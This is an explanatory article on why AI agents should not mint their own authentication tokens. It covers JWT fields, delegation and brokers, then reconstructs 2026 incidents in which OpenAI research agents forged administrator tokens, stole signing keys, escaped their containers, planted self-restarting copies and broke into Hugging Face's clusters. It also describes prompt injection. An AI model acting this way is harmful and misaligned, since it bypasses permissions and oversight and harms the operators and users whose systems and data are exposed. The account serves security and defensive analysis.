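# Identity and credential minting for AI agents: why agents should not create their own authentication tokens

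## What it means for an agent to mint a credential

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may search files, run code or call a service that another company operates. Each service needs to know who is calling and what the caller may do, so the agent presents a credential. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a key, a certificate or a token (a string of data, usually signed and time-limited, that is sent with the request). Minting a credential means creating a new one that other systems will accept, whether it is legitimately issued or forged. Ordinarily another service mints the credentials and the agent only uses them. A small example shows what changes when an agent can mint its own.

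### One request to a calendar

Suppose Dana asks a scheduling agent to find her a free hour next week. The agent has to read Dana's calendar, which is stored on a company's server. Before returning any data, the server has to check who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party is allowed to make it (authorization). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, divides authentication into two parts when an agent acts for someone. The service needs proof of the agent software's identity. It also needs proof of the user's identity and that she meant to give the agent these permissions.

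South recommends that services leave such decisions to a dedicated server, and the calendar company in this example does so. Its login service is the issuer, the service entitled to mint credentials. The login service authenticates Dana, asks her whether the agent may read her calendar, and mints a token. The calendar server is the verifier, which receives the token from the agent and decides whether to accept it. Dana is the principal, the person in whose name the agent acts. The token has a scope, meaning the actions and resources it permits, and an expiry time. If Dana changes her mind before then, the issuer can revoke the token, which makes it invalid.

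### The token, field by field

A widely used format for such tokens is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones (2015), in *RFC 7519*, defined for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. A signed JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the signing algorithm, a set of fields, and the signature. The usual encoding does not hide the fields, so anyone with a copy of the token can read them. Decoded, the fields of Dana's token might look like this:

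```
{
  "iss": "login-service",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent-7" },
  "client_id": "scheduler-app",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "b41f09c2"
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The login service minted it |
| sub (subject) | The token is about Dana and her rights |
| act (acting party) | Scheduling agent 7 is using those rights |
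| client_id | The application that requested the token |
| aud (audience) | Only the calendar service should accept it |
| scope | Reading the calendar, nothing else |
| iat, exp (issued at, expiry) | Seconds since the start of 1970; here the token lasts ten minutes |
| jti (token identifier) | A unique label, useful for logs and revocation |
| signature (separate part) | Ties all of the above to the issuer's signing key |

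Jones left every field in his list optional. *RFC 9068*, Bertocci's later standard for tokens that grant access to a service, makes seven of the fields above mandatory, all except the scope and the acting party. The acting-party field comes from *RFC 8693*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another.

The issuer computes the signature from the header and the fields with a secret signing key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one requires the secret key. Changing a single character of the fields makes the check fail. Bertocci recommends this key pair arrangement. Jones's format also allows a shared secret, where the same key signs and checks, so every verifier that can check a token can also mint one.

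### What the verifier checks, and what it cannot know

Bertocci lists the checks a verifier must make. The header must give the right token type. The issuer field must exactly match the issuer the verifier expects, and the audience field must include the verifier itself. The signature must match a key that the issuer provides, and the verifier must reject any token whose header marks it as unsigned. The current time must be before the expiry, with a few minutes' allowance for differences between clocks. The calendar server then compares the scope with the request. The scope "calendar.read" allows reading Dana's week but not deleting a meeting.

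The server can do all of this without contacting the issuer. This saves a network request at each access, according to *RFC9068* in the documentation for the Authlib software library, and is much of the format's appeal. But if the issuer revoked the token two minutes ago, the server won't detect that unless it checks with the issuer or receives a list of revoked tokens.

The service checking the token also cannot tell who is presenting it. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stress in *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agent identity, that a bearer token carries no proof that the presenter is its rightful holder. They recommend methods that tie a token to a key held by the caller, so that a stolen copy is useless without that key.

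*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

The calendar server cannot observe who used the signing key. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed these fields, and the server assumes that this was the login service. Jones makes that assumption a condition for trusting a JWT at all, saying that the key will typically need to be verifiably under the control of the party that the token names as issuer.

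### Delegation and impersonation

The calendar server would still accept Dana's token without the acting-party field and return her week, but the request would appear to come from Dana herself. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The agent receives Dana's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from her there. With the field, the arrangement is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and acts as Dana's representative.

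Jones and colleagues observe that an issuer can limit an impersonation token's scope or lifetime, or even restrict it to a single use. However, the token does not name the real actor. Bertocci's mandatory field for the requesting application gives only a weak indication of who acted, because the same application may run as thousands of copies, and the field does not record that Dana gave authority to any of them.

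Delegation can also run through several parties. If the scheduling agent passes part of the job to a travel agent, the issuer can list the travel agent in the token as the current actor, with the scheduling agent nested inside that entry. The verifier must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed only as a history.

Current practice falls somewhat short of this. South reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and argues for explicit delegation instead. Fisher and Galluzzo describe people giving agents their own passwords, which rules out delegation because the agent then logs in as the user. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. These figures are second-hand and should be treated with some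 caution, but they are broadly consistent with the other accounts. Even organisations that want delegation lack an agreed way to record it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft proposal, aims to fix inconsistencies in how different token formats represent the acting party.

All of this assumes that someone other than the agent fills in the acting-party field. If the agent fills it in, the field contains only the agent's own claim about its identity.

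### Four powers over a credential

"The agent has access to credentials" can mean that the agent holds a credential, can request one, can derive a narrower one from a credential it already has, or can mint one freely. These cases carry very different risks.

An agent that only holds Dana's token can use it until it expires. If a thief copies the token or a malicious message misleads the agent, the token can be used only to read one calendar for at most ten minutes.

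When an agent requests a token, the issuer decides what goes into it. In the protocol of Jones and colleagues, the agent sends a token that represents Dana, a second token that represents itself, and the service and scope it wants. Dana's token can include a field that names who may act for her, and the issuer can check the agent against it. The issuer then mints a token or refuses. It can also grant a different scope from the one requested, but must then state the scope in its reply. Jones and colleagues point out that an issuer that does not authenticate the requester allows anyone with a stolen token to trade it for others.

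Deriving, or attenuation, means using one credential to make another that permits less. For example, the scheduling agent might want to give a helper access to Tuesday only. If *P(t)* is the set of actions that token *t* permits, then a derived token *t′* must satisfy *P(t′)* ⊆ *P(t)*. An agent cannot do this to an ordinary JWT by itself because any edit breaks the signature, so it has to ask the issuer for a new token. Some other formats let the holder add restrictions without the issuer's help, which could be useful for agents that delegate to one another.

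Free minting removes the bound, because whoever has the signing key can fill in every field, and the new token need not be related to any token the agent received before. A service that signs whatever the agent submits gives it the same power, even if the key never leaves protected hardware. So does an administrator account that can create users and keys without limit.

However, not every secret key an agent holds is a minting key. That depends on what verifiers accept the key's signature as proof of. If the calendar server has a key registered to scheduling agent 7 and accepts its signatures only as proof that agent 7 is calling, the agent can use that key to prove its own identity, but not to claim Dana's identity or extend its own scope.

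### The argument against free minting

A verifier accepts any token that passes its checks and has no access to the token's history. Bertocci adds that when an issuer publishes several keys, the verifier cannot determine which one should have signed a given access token and must accept any of them, so an attacker who obtains one key can sign tokens that pass.

Whoever can sign tokens can set their own permissions. With the login service's key, the scheduling agent could replace "calendar.read" with a scope that allows deletion, or with an administrator's scope if the server recognises one. It could also change the expiry from ten minutes to ten years, because none of Bertocci's checks limits a token's lifetime. The sample token in his standard is valid for about 245 days and a sample in the token-exchange standard for sixty seconds, and the rules permit both. A verifier could set its own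 limit, but the agent would then just have to sign new tokens more often.

The signer can also use any name. It can put Dana, Dana's manager or the system administrator in the subject field, and another agent or nothing in the acting-party field. Bertocci warns issuers not to let applications choose their own identifiers if those identifiers end up in the subject field, because a malicious application could choose the identifier of a highly privileged user. An agent with the signing key could write that identifier into the field directly.

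Revoking individual tokens stops working too. If the calendar company notices a suspicious token and blocks its identifier, the agent can sign another with a new identifier that isn't on the blocklist. The company can end this only by withdrawing the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with that key and forces those users and programs to obtain new ones. A verifier can detect forged tokens by checking every token with the issuer, provided the issuer keeps a list of the tokens it minted, but this gives up the saving in network requests that made the format attractive.

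Finally, the records are wrong, because the calendar server logs whatever the token contains. If the agent put Dana's name in the subject field and left out the acting party, the log shows Dana reading, or deleting, her own appointments, and investigators who trust it will question her. In Fierce Network's interview *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo made the same point about signing keys in general, saying that after a key compromise it becomes "much, much more challenging" to detect attacks and deal with them.

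These steps work for anyone who has the key, whether or not they are an AI or have bad intentions. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for US federal agencies, responds to recent incidents at major cloud providers in which tokens were stolen, altered or forged. (On 15 September 2026, NIST announced that the report itself was available.) The draft recommends limiting how far verifiers trust any one signing key and requiring every token to state its audience and scope, so that a compromised key does less damage. The force of the argument therefore depends on how much access the key gives, which is little if only one verifier accepts it for one low-value scope, and nearly total if it belongs to a company-wide login service.

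### What agents add to an old problem

Even if the argument holds for any key holder, agents deserve special attention, partly because text can mislead them. A conventional calendar program only displays a meeting's description, but an agent reads it with the same model that reads its instructions. A stranger can send Dana an invitation with instructions for the agent in the description, a technique known as prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, since an attacker can redirect an agent or abuse its tools without altering the underlying model. Someone who writes a document that an agent reads may therefore gain effective control of a signing key the agent holds.

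Security researchers call a related failure the confused deputy, a name from a short 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to write debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting as a deputy for both the system's operators and the user, and it used the operators' authority to carry out the user's request. An agent that reads Dana's mail and holds her permissions can be confused in the same way, and anyone who can send her a message can submit the request. A narrow token limits what a confused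 agent can do, although the agent may still reveal Dana's appointments to the wrong person. Letting the agent mint tokens freely removes that limit.

Agents also reach their goals by routes that nobody planned. Fisher and Galluzzo expect them to try several paths to an objective, and think that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or using forgotten credentials it finds. An ordinary script stops when it meets a "permission denied" error, but an agent may treat the error as an obstacle to get around, and it can do that by minting a token if a signing key is within reach. Agents have already forged administrator tokens for a package server at OpenAI, in June and July 2026.

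Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, a category that includes ordinary software accounts as well as agents, which found 144 of them for every human identity. The same agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, some for only a few minutes. Every copy that carries a signing key is another place the key can leak from, and signatures can't distinguish copies that share a key. But letting agents make their own credentials would be quick and convenient, because short-lived agents need many short-lived credentials and no human can approve each one.

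### Administrators do it every day

That convenience leads to what is probably the best objection to the argument. Administrators routinely create accounts and keys, and so does the software that deploys programs to servers, which generates a credential for each new service it starts. Companies now give this kind of work to agents, and an agent that sets up a database has to get a password for it from somewhere. If a fifty-line script may create credentials, it is reasonable to ask why a far more capable program may not. The issuer is itself a program that someone has trusted with the key.

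An agent's work requires that it be able to request new credentials, but not that it decide what they contain. The agent can ask for a database password with certain rights for one hour, and a separate service, often called a broker, can check the request against rules the agent cannot edit, then issue the password, narrow its rights or refuse. Scripts and issuers also create credentials, but programmers decided in advance which ones they create and under what conditions, and a reviewer can read those conditions in the code. An agent that mints credentials decides this while it runs, partly on the basis of text from strangers.

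This seems right, but it moves some of the difficulty into the broker's rules. Someone has to write them before knowing what the agent will need, and South acknowledges that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Rules loose enough never to interrupt the agent may grant almost anything it asks for. The broker can refer hard cases to a person, which works while there are few of them. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the likely result of frequent approval requests to a known attack on login systems, in which the attacker sends approval prompts to a user's phone until the user taps "allow" to make them stop.

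## OpenAI's package server: agents forge administrator tokens

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI already had a separate server to mint tokens, and agents in the company's research runs could only request them. Even so, agents obtained administrator tokens for that server three times between 26 June and 19 July, each time by a different route.

This history comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models behaved, but the dates and token details below depend largely on OpenAI's account of its own failures.

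The agents were in training and evaluation runs with reduced safeguards, and many were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An internal research model trained for persistence did much of the damage. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. So the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would attack an issuer. But anyone with the same access could have exploited the server's faults.

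Agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in the server's software, used the server to escape their isolated environment, and then broke into Hugging Face.

### One server and one shared credential

The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and forwards software packages (ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing their own). OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated computing environment, and configured the containers to fetch packages from Artifactory instead of the public internet. This reduced the agents' outside contact and made installation more reliable.

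Runs needed a credential to fetch packages, and OpenAI gave many of them the same one. OpenAI describes this as a design decision and gives no reason beyond package access. It probably did this for convenience, since all the runs needed much the same packages and a credential for reading them seems fairly harmless.

However, this credential also allowed writing. From May onwards, agents used it to leave files on the server for one another, which did not require exploiting any flaw. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a post by its technology chief Yoav Landman, concludes that "any accessible resource will be found and used". Because runs shared the credential, OpenAI could not tell which run had acted from a log entry that contained only the credential, and could not revoke it for one misbehaving run without cutting off all the others.

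Artifactory both issued and verified its access tokens. According to JFrog's documentation, *Access Tokens*, a private key signs the tokens and a matching certificate verifies them. Anyone who could get a token with administrator scope signed with that key would therefore control the server.

| Date (2026) | What agents obtained | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | An administrator token signed by the server itself | The issuer's check on a token presented for renewal, which the shared credential put within reach |
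| 9 July | Anonymous tokens valid for one year | The issuer's check on who was asking |
| 13 July | The signing key, and an administrator token made with it | Storage of the key |
| 19 July | A new administrator token, minted by agents of another model | Clean-up between runs |

### 26 June: the server signs a forgery

Like many issuers, Artifactory can renew a token that is about to expire. It should first check that the old token is genuine, then sign a replacement that permits no more than the old one. On the evening of 26 June, an agent with the shared credential presented a token it had written itself, which claimed administrator scope and had an invalid signature. Artifactory returned a validly signed token with administrator privileges.

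The replacement token granted no permissions beyond those in the token that the agent had presented, so it formally satisfied the rule for derived tokens, *P(t′)* ⊆ *P(t)*. But the rule offers no protection unless the issuer first establishes that *t* is valid. The agent did not need to use the signing key on this occasion, because the issuer signed the contents that the agent had chosen.

JFrog published an advisory on 27 July describing such a flaw, in which a faulty signature check let non-administrators obtain a signed administrator token. The advisory's wording suggests that the agents used this flaw, but The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted in July that neither company had said which of the published flaws they used. JFrog's list also includes a flaw in older versions where the server checked a token's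 signature and issuer but not its scope, and an earlier critical flaw, from 2024, in the way the server created tokens.

Within 22 minutes of getting the token, agents had created two administrator accounts, which would remain after the token expired. They also used their new privileges to install scripts that ran commands on the server. OpenAI later showed a slide with the reasoning of an agent that had found the flaw, including the words "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

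The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent probing the network for open services. It did not flag the new token or the new accounts. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

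The agents had access for about nine days and lost it because they overloaded the server. Artifactory became unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorized account and the scripts, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the token functions that the agents had abused. It reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

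### 9 July: tokens for callers without a name

These changes closed the June route but did not stop agents from obtaining tokens. On 9 July the rebuilt server issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. OpenAI gives this event one entry in its timeline and adds that later attempts to gain administrator privileges failed.

The issuer had minted credentials without establishing who would use them. Ten days after the shared credential was removed, parts of the server's cache were readable without any login. The removal may have contributed, since the runs still needed packages, but this is a guess. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the product's release notes, say that anonymous access is off by default and advise against it in production. If OpenAI turned it on to replace the shared credential, requests no longer carried a credential identifying even the large group of runs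 they came from.

Probably nobody chose the token's lifetime, since one year is the default maximum for users who are not administrators, according to JFrog's documentation on creating tokens. It is a strange default for agents in temporary containers, because a token could remain valid for months after the run that requested it ended.

Even so, this was the least harmful of the four events, because the tokens' scope was limited and the limit held. The server had also issued the tokens itself, so it could in principle recognise and revoke them individually.

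### 13 July: the key leaves the server

By the morning of 13 July, agents could run their own code inside Artifactory. They read the token-signing key and used it to forge an administrator token, which the server accepted. A day earlier, agents had done something similar with signing material from Hugging Face. Half an hour after forging the Artifactory token, the agents used it to query eight administrator-only functions and obtained a full list of users, groups, permissions and licences.

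This time the failure was in how the key was stored. Artifactory processed packages from outside, some of which agents could choose or write, and code running in Artifactory could read the key that controlled every account. Encryption added little protection, since agents later decrypted a stored copy of the key with material they found alongside it, according to OpenAI.

If the key had been kept in a separate signing service or in protected hardware, agents in control of Artifactory could still have forged tokens by submitting them for signature, but only while they controlled the server. Instead, a copy of the key ended up on an external site, so minting tokens no longer required access to the server.

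OpenAI did not discover the theft for six days. The forged token passed the signature check, but comparing the tokens used with the tokens issued might have exposed it.

### 19 July: another model finds the key

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, agents running a different internal model searched the server's cache. The model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model, but OpenAI had trained it differently. The agents found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all of these in areas that anyone could read without logging in. The agents decrypted the key and minted a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

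These agents did not have to steal the key again, because the earlier ones had left everything they needed. OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July could not have prevented this, since the theft came a week later. There was no routine clean-up between runs, and OpenAI had no sign that there was anything to clean up. Each run had its own container, but the containers shared a server whose storage outlasted them, so an agent in one run could leave a credential for an agent in another, even one running a different model.

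The same day, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. They included sensor credentials from the company's own monitoring tool, as well as Artifactory's "master" and "join" keys. According to JFrog, services use the join key to register with the server, so replacing the signing key alone might have left another way in.

### Why the agents needed no lasting foothold

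Intruders usually leave something behind so that they can return, such as a hidden account or a program that runs at every restart. The agents did this in June, and responders found the account and scripts on 5 July. OpenAI observes that in July the agents no longer needed to keep an implant on the target because they could generate new administrator credentials.

Signing a token is a calculation that anyone with the key can do on any computer. Even if the agents had lost all access to Artifactory, they could have signed a new token a week later, and the server would have had no record of it until they used it. A responder could delete every suspicious account, end every session and reinstall the software, but the server would still accept newly forged tokens if it trusted the same key.

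Revoking tokens one at a time does not help either, because whoever holds the key can keep signing new ones. According to JFrog's *View and Revoke Tokens*, an older documentation page, Artifactory administrators revoke a token by its identifier, and only if its lifetime exceeds a set threshold. They may not learn a forged token's identifier until someone uses the token.

The effective remedy is to replace the key, but this also invalidates legitimate tokens. JFrog's *Resetting Token Certificates* describes how an administrator can keep existing tokens working by copying the old certificate into a folder of trusted ones. That is reasonable for a routine key change, but after a theft it would defeat the purpose, because the server would still accept any token signed with the stolen key, including tokens forged after the reset.

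### What OpenAI removed

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led to the discovery of the agents. It flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles associated with Artifactory, so this time monitoring had detected the identity misuse directly. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 of the server's repositories and shut down six computing environments that agents had started. OpenAI's timeline gives creation dates for only three administrator accounts, two of them from 26 June, so it's unclear when agents made most of the 22.

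Deleting the accounts was necessary, but anyone with the signing key could still have minted an administrator token and created a twenty-third. OpenAI does not list a reset of that key among its first measures. It did begin a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, including its database and storage, and it blocked research runs from reaching Artifactory before removing the product from that environment. These measures deal with the stolen key more thoroughly than any revocation could, since a signing key is useless once no verifier accepts its signatures. However, the runs lost the package service they had relied on.

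OpenAI's longer-term plan mostly covers stricter network limits, stronger isolation, automated security testing and monitoring. It includes a common standard for monitoring identity and access systems, and the alert of 19 July supports the need for one. The plan has much less on how agents will get credentials or which service will decide what those credentials contain.

### JFrog's account and the attacks since August

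JFrog presents the episode mainly as a successful, fast repair. In a 5 August update, Landman said the server was "fully patched" less than two days after the first security event.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. Agents forged their first administrator token on 26 June, and the rebuilt server came online nine days later. The claim could fit if it counts from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the compromise, but even then "fully patched" can't include the further flaws that agents exploited over the following week. JFrog began publishing its advisories on the June and July flaws on 27 July. Fast patching is valuable, but it does not disable keys that have already been stolen.

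On 28 August JFrog disclosed another critical flaw in Artifactory, which could give administrator privileges to an attacker with network access but no credentials. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that attackers began exploiting it within days. On 5 September JFrog disabled remote installation of plugins by default; the scripts that agents had installed in June were plugins. By mid-September attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws, according to Smith (2026) in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*. None of these accounts attributes the new attacks to AI agents.

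The attackers nonetheless used their access in a familiar way, creating administrator tokens for themselves, according to a security specialist quoted in SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*. Another specialist quoted there advised companies to revoke and reissue every administrator token on any server that had run a vulnerable version. That is enough if the attackers only had the server issue tokens to them, but if they also copied the signing key, the company has to replace the key as well.

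## Hugging Face: agents issue themselves identities

While some of OpenAI's agents attacked the company's package server, others were collecting identities inside Hugging Face. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to the test they were taking, and they tried to steal the solutions. According to OpenAI, in under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They did most of this by presenting credentials that the servers were built to accept.

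Hugging Face published two accounts of the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a detailed timeline, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, using its own records and logs recovered from an outside server that the agents had taken over as a base.

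### From a dataset to the whole cluster

The agents first posed as ordinary users. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials where agents in other runs could use them. The next day an agent published a dataset with settings that made Hugging Face's software return private files from the machine processing the dataset. These files contained credentials for production systems. A second flaw let agents run their own code there.

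The machine belonged to a cluster, a group of computers (called nodes) that the software Kubernetes manages as one system. Programs in a cluster run in units called pods. Each pod acts under a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person. The table lists, in order, the identities the agents used on 11 July. The times come from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in articles by two companies that sell security products, Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and Everywan's *136 keys in one object*.

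| Time (UTC) | Identity gained | How |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The data-processing pod | Read a token stored in the pod |
| By 17:33 | The node that ran the pod | Read the node's temporary cloud credentials |
| By 19:53 | The cluster's storage driver | Requested tokens from the cluster |
| 19:53 | Administrator of the node | Started a pod with full access to the node, using the driver's rights |
| 19:59 | A user of an internal database | Used a stored password |
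| 20:23 to 21:32 | Many internal services | Read the cluster's stored secrets |
| 21:23 | A device on the private network | Enrolled with a stolen key |
| 22:43 | The connector that managed access to clusters | Used its stolen credential |
| Later | Identities of the agents' choosing | Signed tokens with a stolen key |

### Reading stored credentials

Several of these steps required only reading a file or calling an internal address. Everywan points out that Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod unless an administrator turns this off. An agent that could run code in the pod could therefore also read the pod's token. Cloud providers also give each rented computer an internal address, called a metadata service, where programs can fetch that computer's temporary credentials. The pod could reach this address, although it had no need to act as the node it ran on.

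The agents copied the node's credentials and used them from two outside hosting providers. Amazon's cloud still accepted them because nothing checked whether they were being used where they had been issued. The database password was even easier to use, since it never expired and the agents had already read it from the pod's settings.

However, the node's credentials gave limited rights. OpenAI describes one agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, that used such credentials to inspect a node and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent got past this limit by asking the cluster for a different identity.

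### The cluster mints tokens on request

The Kubernetes TokenRequest interface issues fresh service-account tokens to authorized callers. Nodes need it to supply tokens to the pods they run and to replace those tokens before they expire. An agent acting as the node requested tokens for the storage driver, which connects pods to storage, and the cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours.

The agent requested these tokens rather than stealing or forging them. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, trackr.live's 2026 analysis of the intrusion as an identity failure, calls this the supported and correct way to obtain a service-account token. But the storage driver was allowed to create pods anywhere in the cluster, so the agent gained rights that its own credentials had not given it directly. This breaks the rule for derived tokens, *P(t′)* ⊆ *P(t)*, under which a holder can pass on no more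 rights than it has. TokenRequest does not follow that rule, because it checks whether the caller may request a token for a given account and then issues one with all of that account's rights.

A program that is allowed to request tokens for an account is therefore about as powerful as the account itself. This power to mint tokens is limited, because the cluster controls which accounts the program can request tokens for and what those accounts can do. An administrator who looked only at what the node could do directly would have badly underestimated its power.

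The agent used its new rights to start a pod with full access to the node's files, and no rule in the cluster blocked such a pod. The pod gave the agent control of the node. The agent then spread copies of its software across eleven nodes, where they restarted themselves if someone deleted them.

Limiting the tokens' audience would probably not have prevented this. The cluster's control interface would reject a token meant only for the storage service, but TokenRequest lets the caller choose the audience. Newer versions of Kubernetes restrict which audiences a node may request. According to trackr.live, this restriction would very likely have allowed the request anyway, because nearly every pod uses the audience in question. Restricting each node to requesting tokens for accounts its own pods use might not have helped either, because storage drivers commonly run on every node. Removing the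 driver's permission to create pods across the cluster would have been more effective, because the agent could still have obtained the same token but done much less with it.

### One object with 136 keys

The agents used their control of the node and the storage driver's tokens to read the cluster's secret objects, where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One production object held 136 keys. In a passage that Delinea quotes, Hugging Face wrote, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it."

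Encrypting the stored data would not have helped, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it. That permission covers the whole object, so a single read exposed all 136 keys. Everywan recommends splitting such collections, which is sensible only if different permissions protect the parts, since agents that could read every object in the cluster would have read the smaller ones too.

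One of the keys could enroll devices in Hugging Face's VPN, a private network that connects machines over the internet. A company can give such a key to automated build machines so they can join without a person logging in. Each device receives its own network identity. In this case it also received a label for build automation, which gave it access to the internal networks where Hugging Face builds and tests its software. The agents first enrolled the compromised node and later the outside server they used as a base. According to OpenAI, this let them bypass network restrictions around Hugging Face's code repositories.

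Delinea and Everywan both report 181 enrolments over the campaign. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes them as 181 devices that the agents reached, which looks like a misreading. The enrolments did not necessarily come from 181 different machines, because the agents ran the VPN software in a mode that kept its identity only in memory, so a restart would probably have required another enrolment.

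Each use of the VPN key also minted a new identity that the network recognised. Removing a suspicious device would have achieved little while the key still worked. An enrolment key that worked only once, or only from the build machines' own addresses, would have limited the agents to far fewer identities.

### A broker's credential opens every cluster

The 136-key object also contained the credential of an internal connector that brokered access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all the clusters, and on each of them that credential belonged to Kubernetes' built-in administrator group.

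At 22:43 the connector returned its full list of clusters, about 54 destinations by OpenAI's count, with the addresses and certificates needed to reach them. The agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and Delinea reports that they reached most of the others the same way. Hugging Face acknowledged, "We had wrongly provisioned that broker."

A broker is meant to spare its callers from needing broad credentials. A caller asks for access to one cluster, and the broker decides whether to grant it without revealing its own credential. This protection depends on callers going through the broker. The agents instead presented the connector's credential directly to the clusters, which treated them as the connector, so they bypassed any rules it had about who could do what. If a broker has broad, shared authority, anyone who captures its credential gets all of that authority.

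Sharing the credential also made it harder to trace, because its use did not reveal which cluster it had come from. According to Everywan, Hugging Face has since decided to give the connector a separate credential for each cluster. An agent that read one cluster's credential would then gain access only to that cluster, which it had already compromised. An agent that took over the connector could still collect all the credentials, so each cluster also needs to limit what the connector may do there.

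### The stolen signing key

The other secrets included the private key that signed JWTs for some of Hugging Face's services. The agents used it to mint what Hugging Face called "short-lived, correctly-signed identity tokens". They could fill in the tokens' fields themselves, and no longer had to find an existing credential or request one from the cluster.

trackr.live notes that Hugging Face established only that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried. Other services might have rejected them, since a service can reject a correctly signed token if it has the wrong issuer or audience, or if the user it names lacks permission.

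The audience field gives little protection against an attacker who has the signing key, because the attacker can fill it in. trackr.live acknowledges that it was wrong to claim at first that a separate audience for each service would have limited the damage from the stolen key. Separate audiences limit the use of a stolen token, but limiting the damage from a stolen key requires separate keys, with each service trusting only the ones it needs.

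Hugging Face replaced the signing key, but services often keep a local copy of the issuer's public keys and refresh it only occasionally. A service that still has the old public key will accept forged tokens until it updates its copy or the tokens expire. The company therefore needs to know how often each service refreshes its keys, and trackr.live suspects that most organisations have never written this down.

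### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The most important disagreement is over what the agents read with forged tokens. According to Delinea's reading of the timeline, Hugging Face saw the agents use the tokens to read only their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731 MB private file from "a user's account". The file belonged to CyberGym, a security benchmark related to the agents' test.

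The two versions could describe the same download if the agents were already using that account through an exposed credential, but this is a guess. Otherwise, the forged tokens gave access to somebody else's private data. OpenAI's version seems more likely to be complete, since it came a month later and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its agents had done.

Hugging Face describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents in separate runs, using two models and sharing credentials through a message board. One agent, for example, took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The difference matters for revocation because many agents could have used a credential that one agent stole. Hugging Face's reconstruction relied heavily on logs from one outside server, so it may have missed activity that did not pass through that server.

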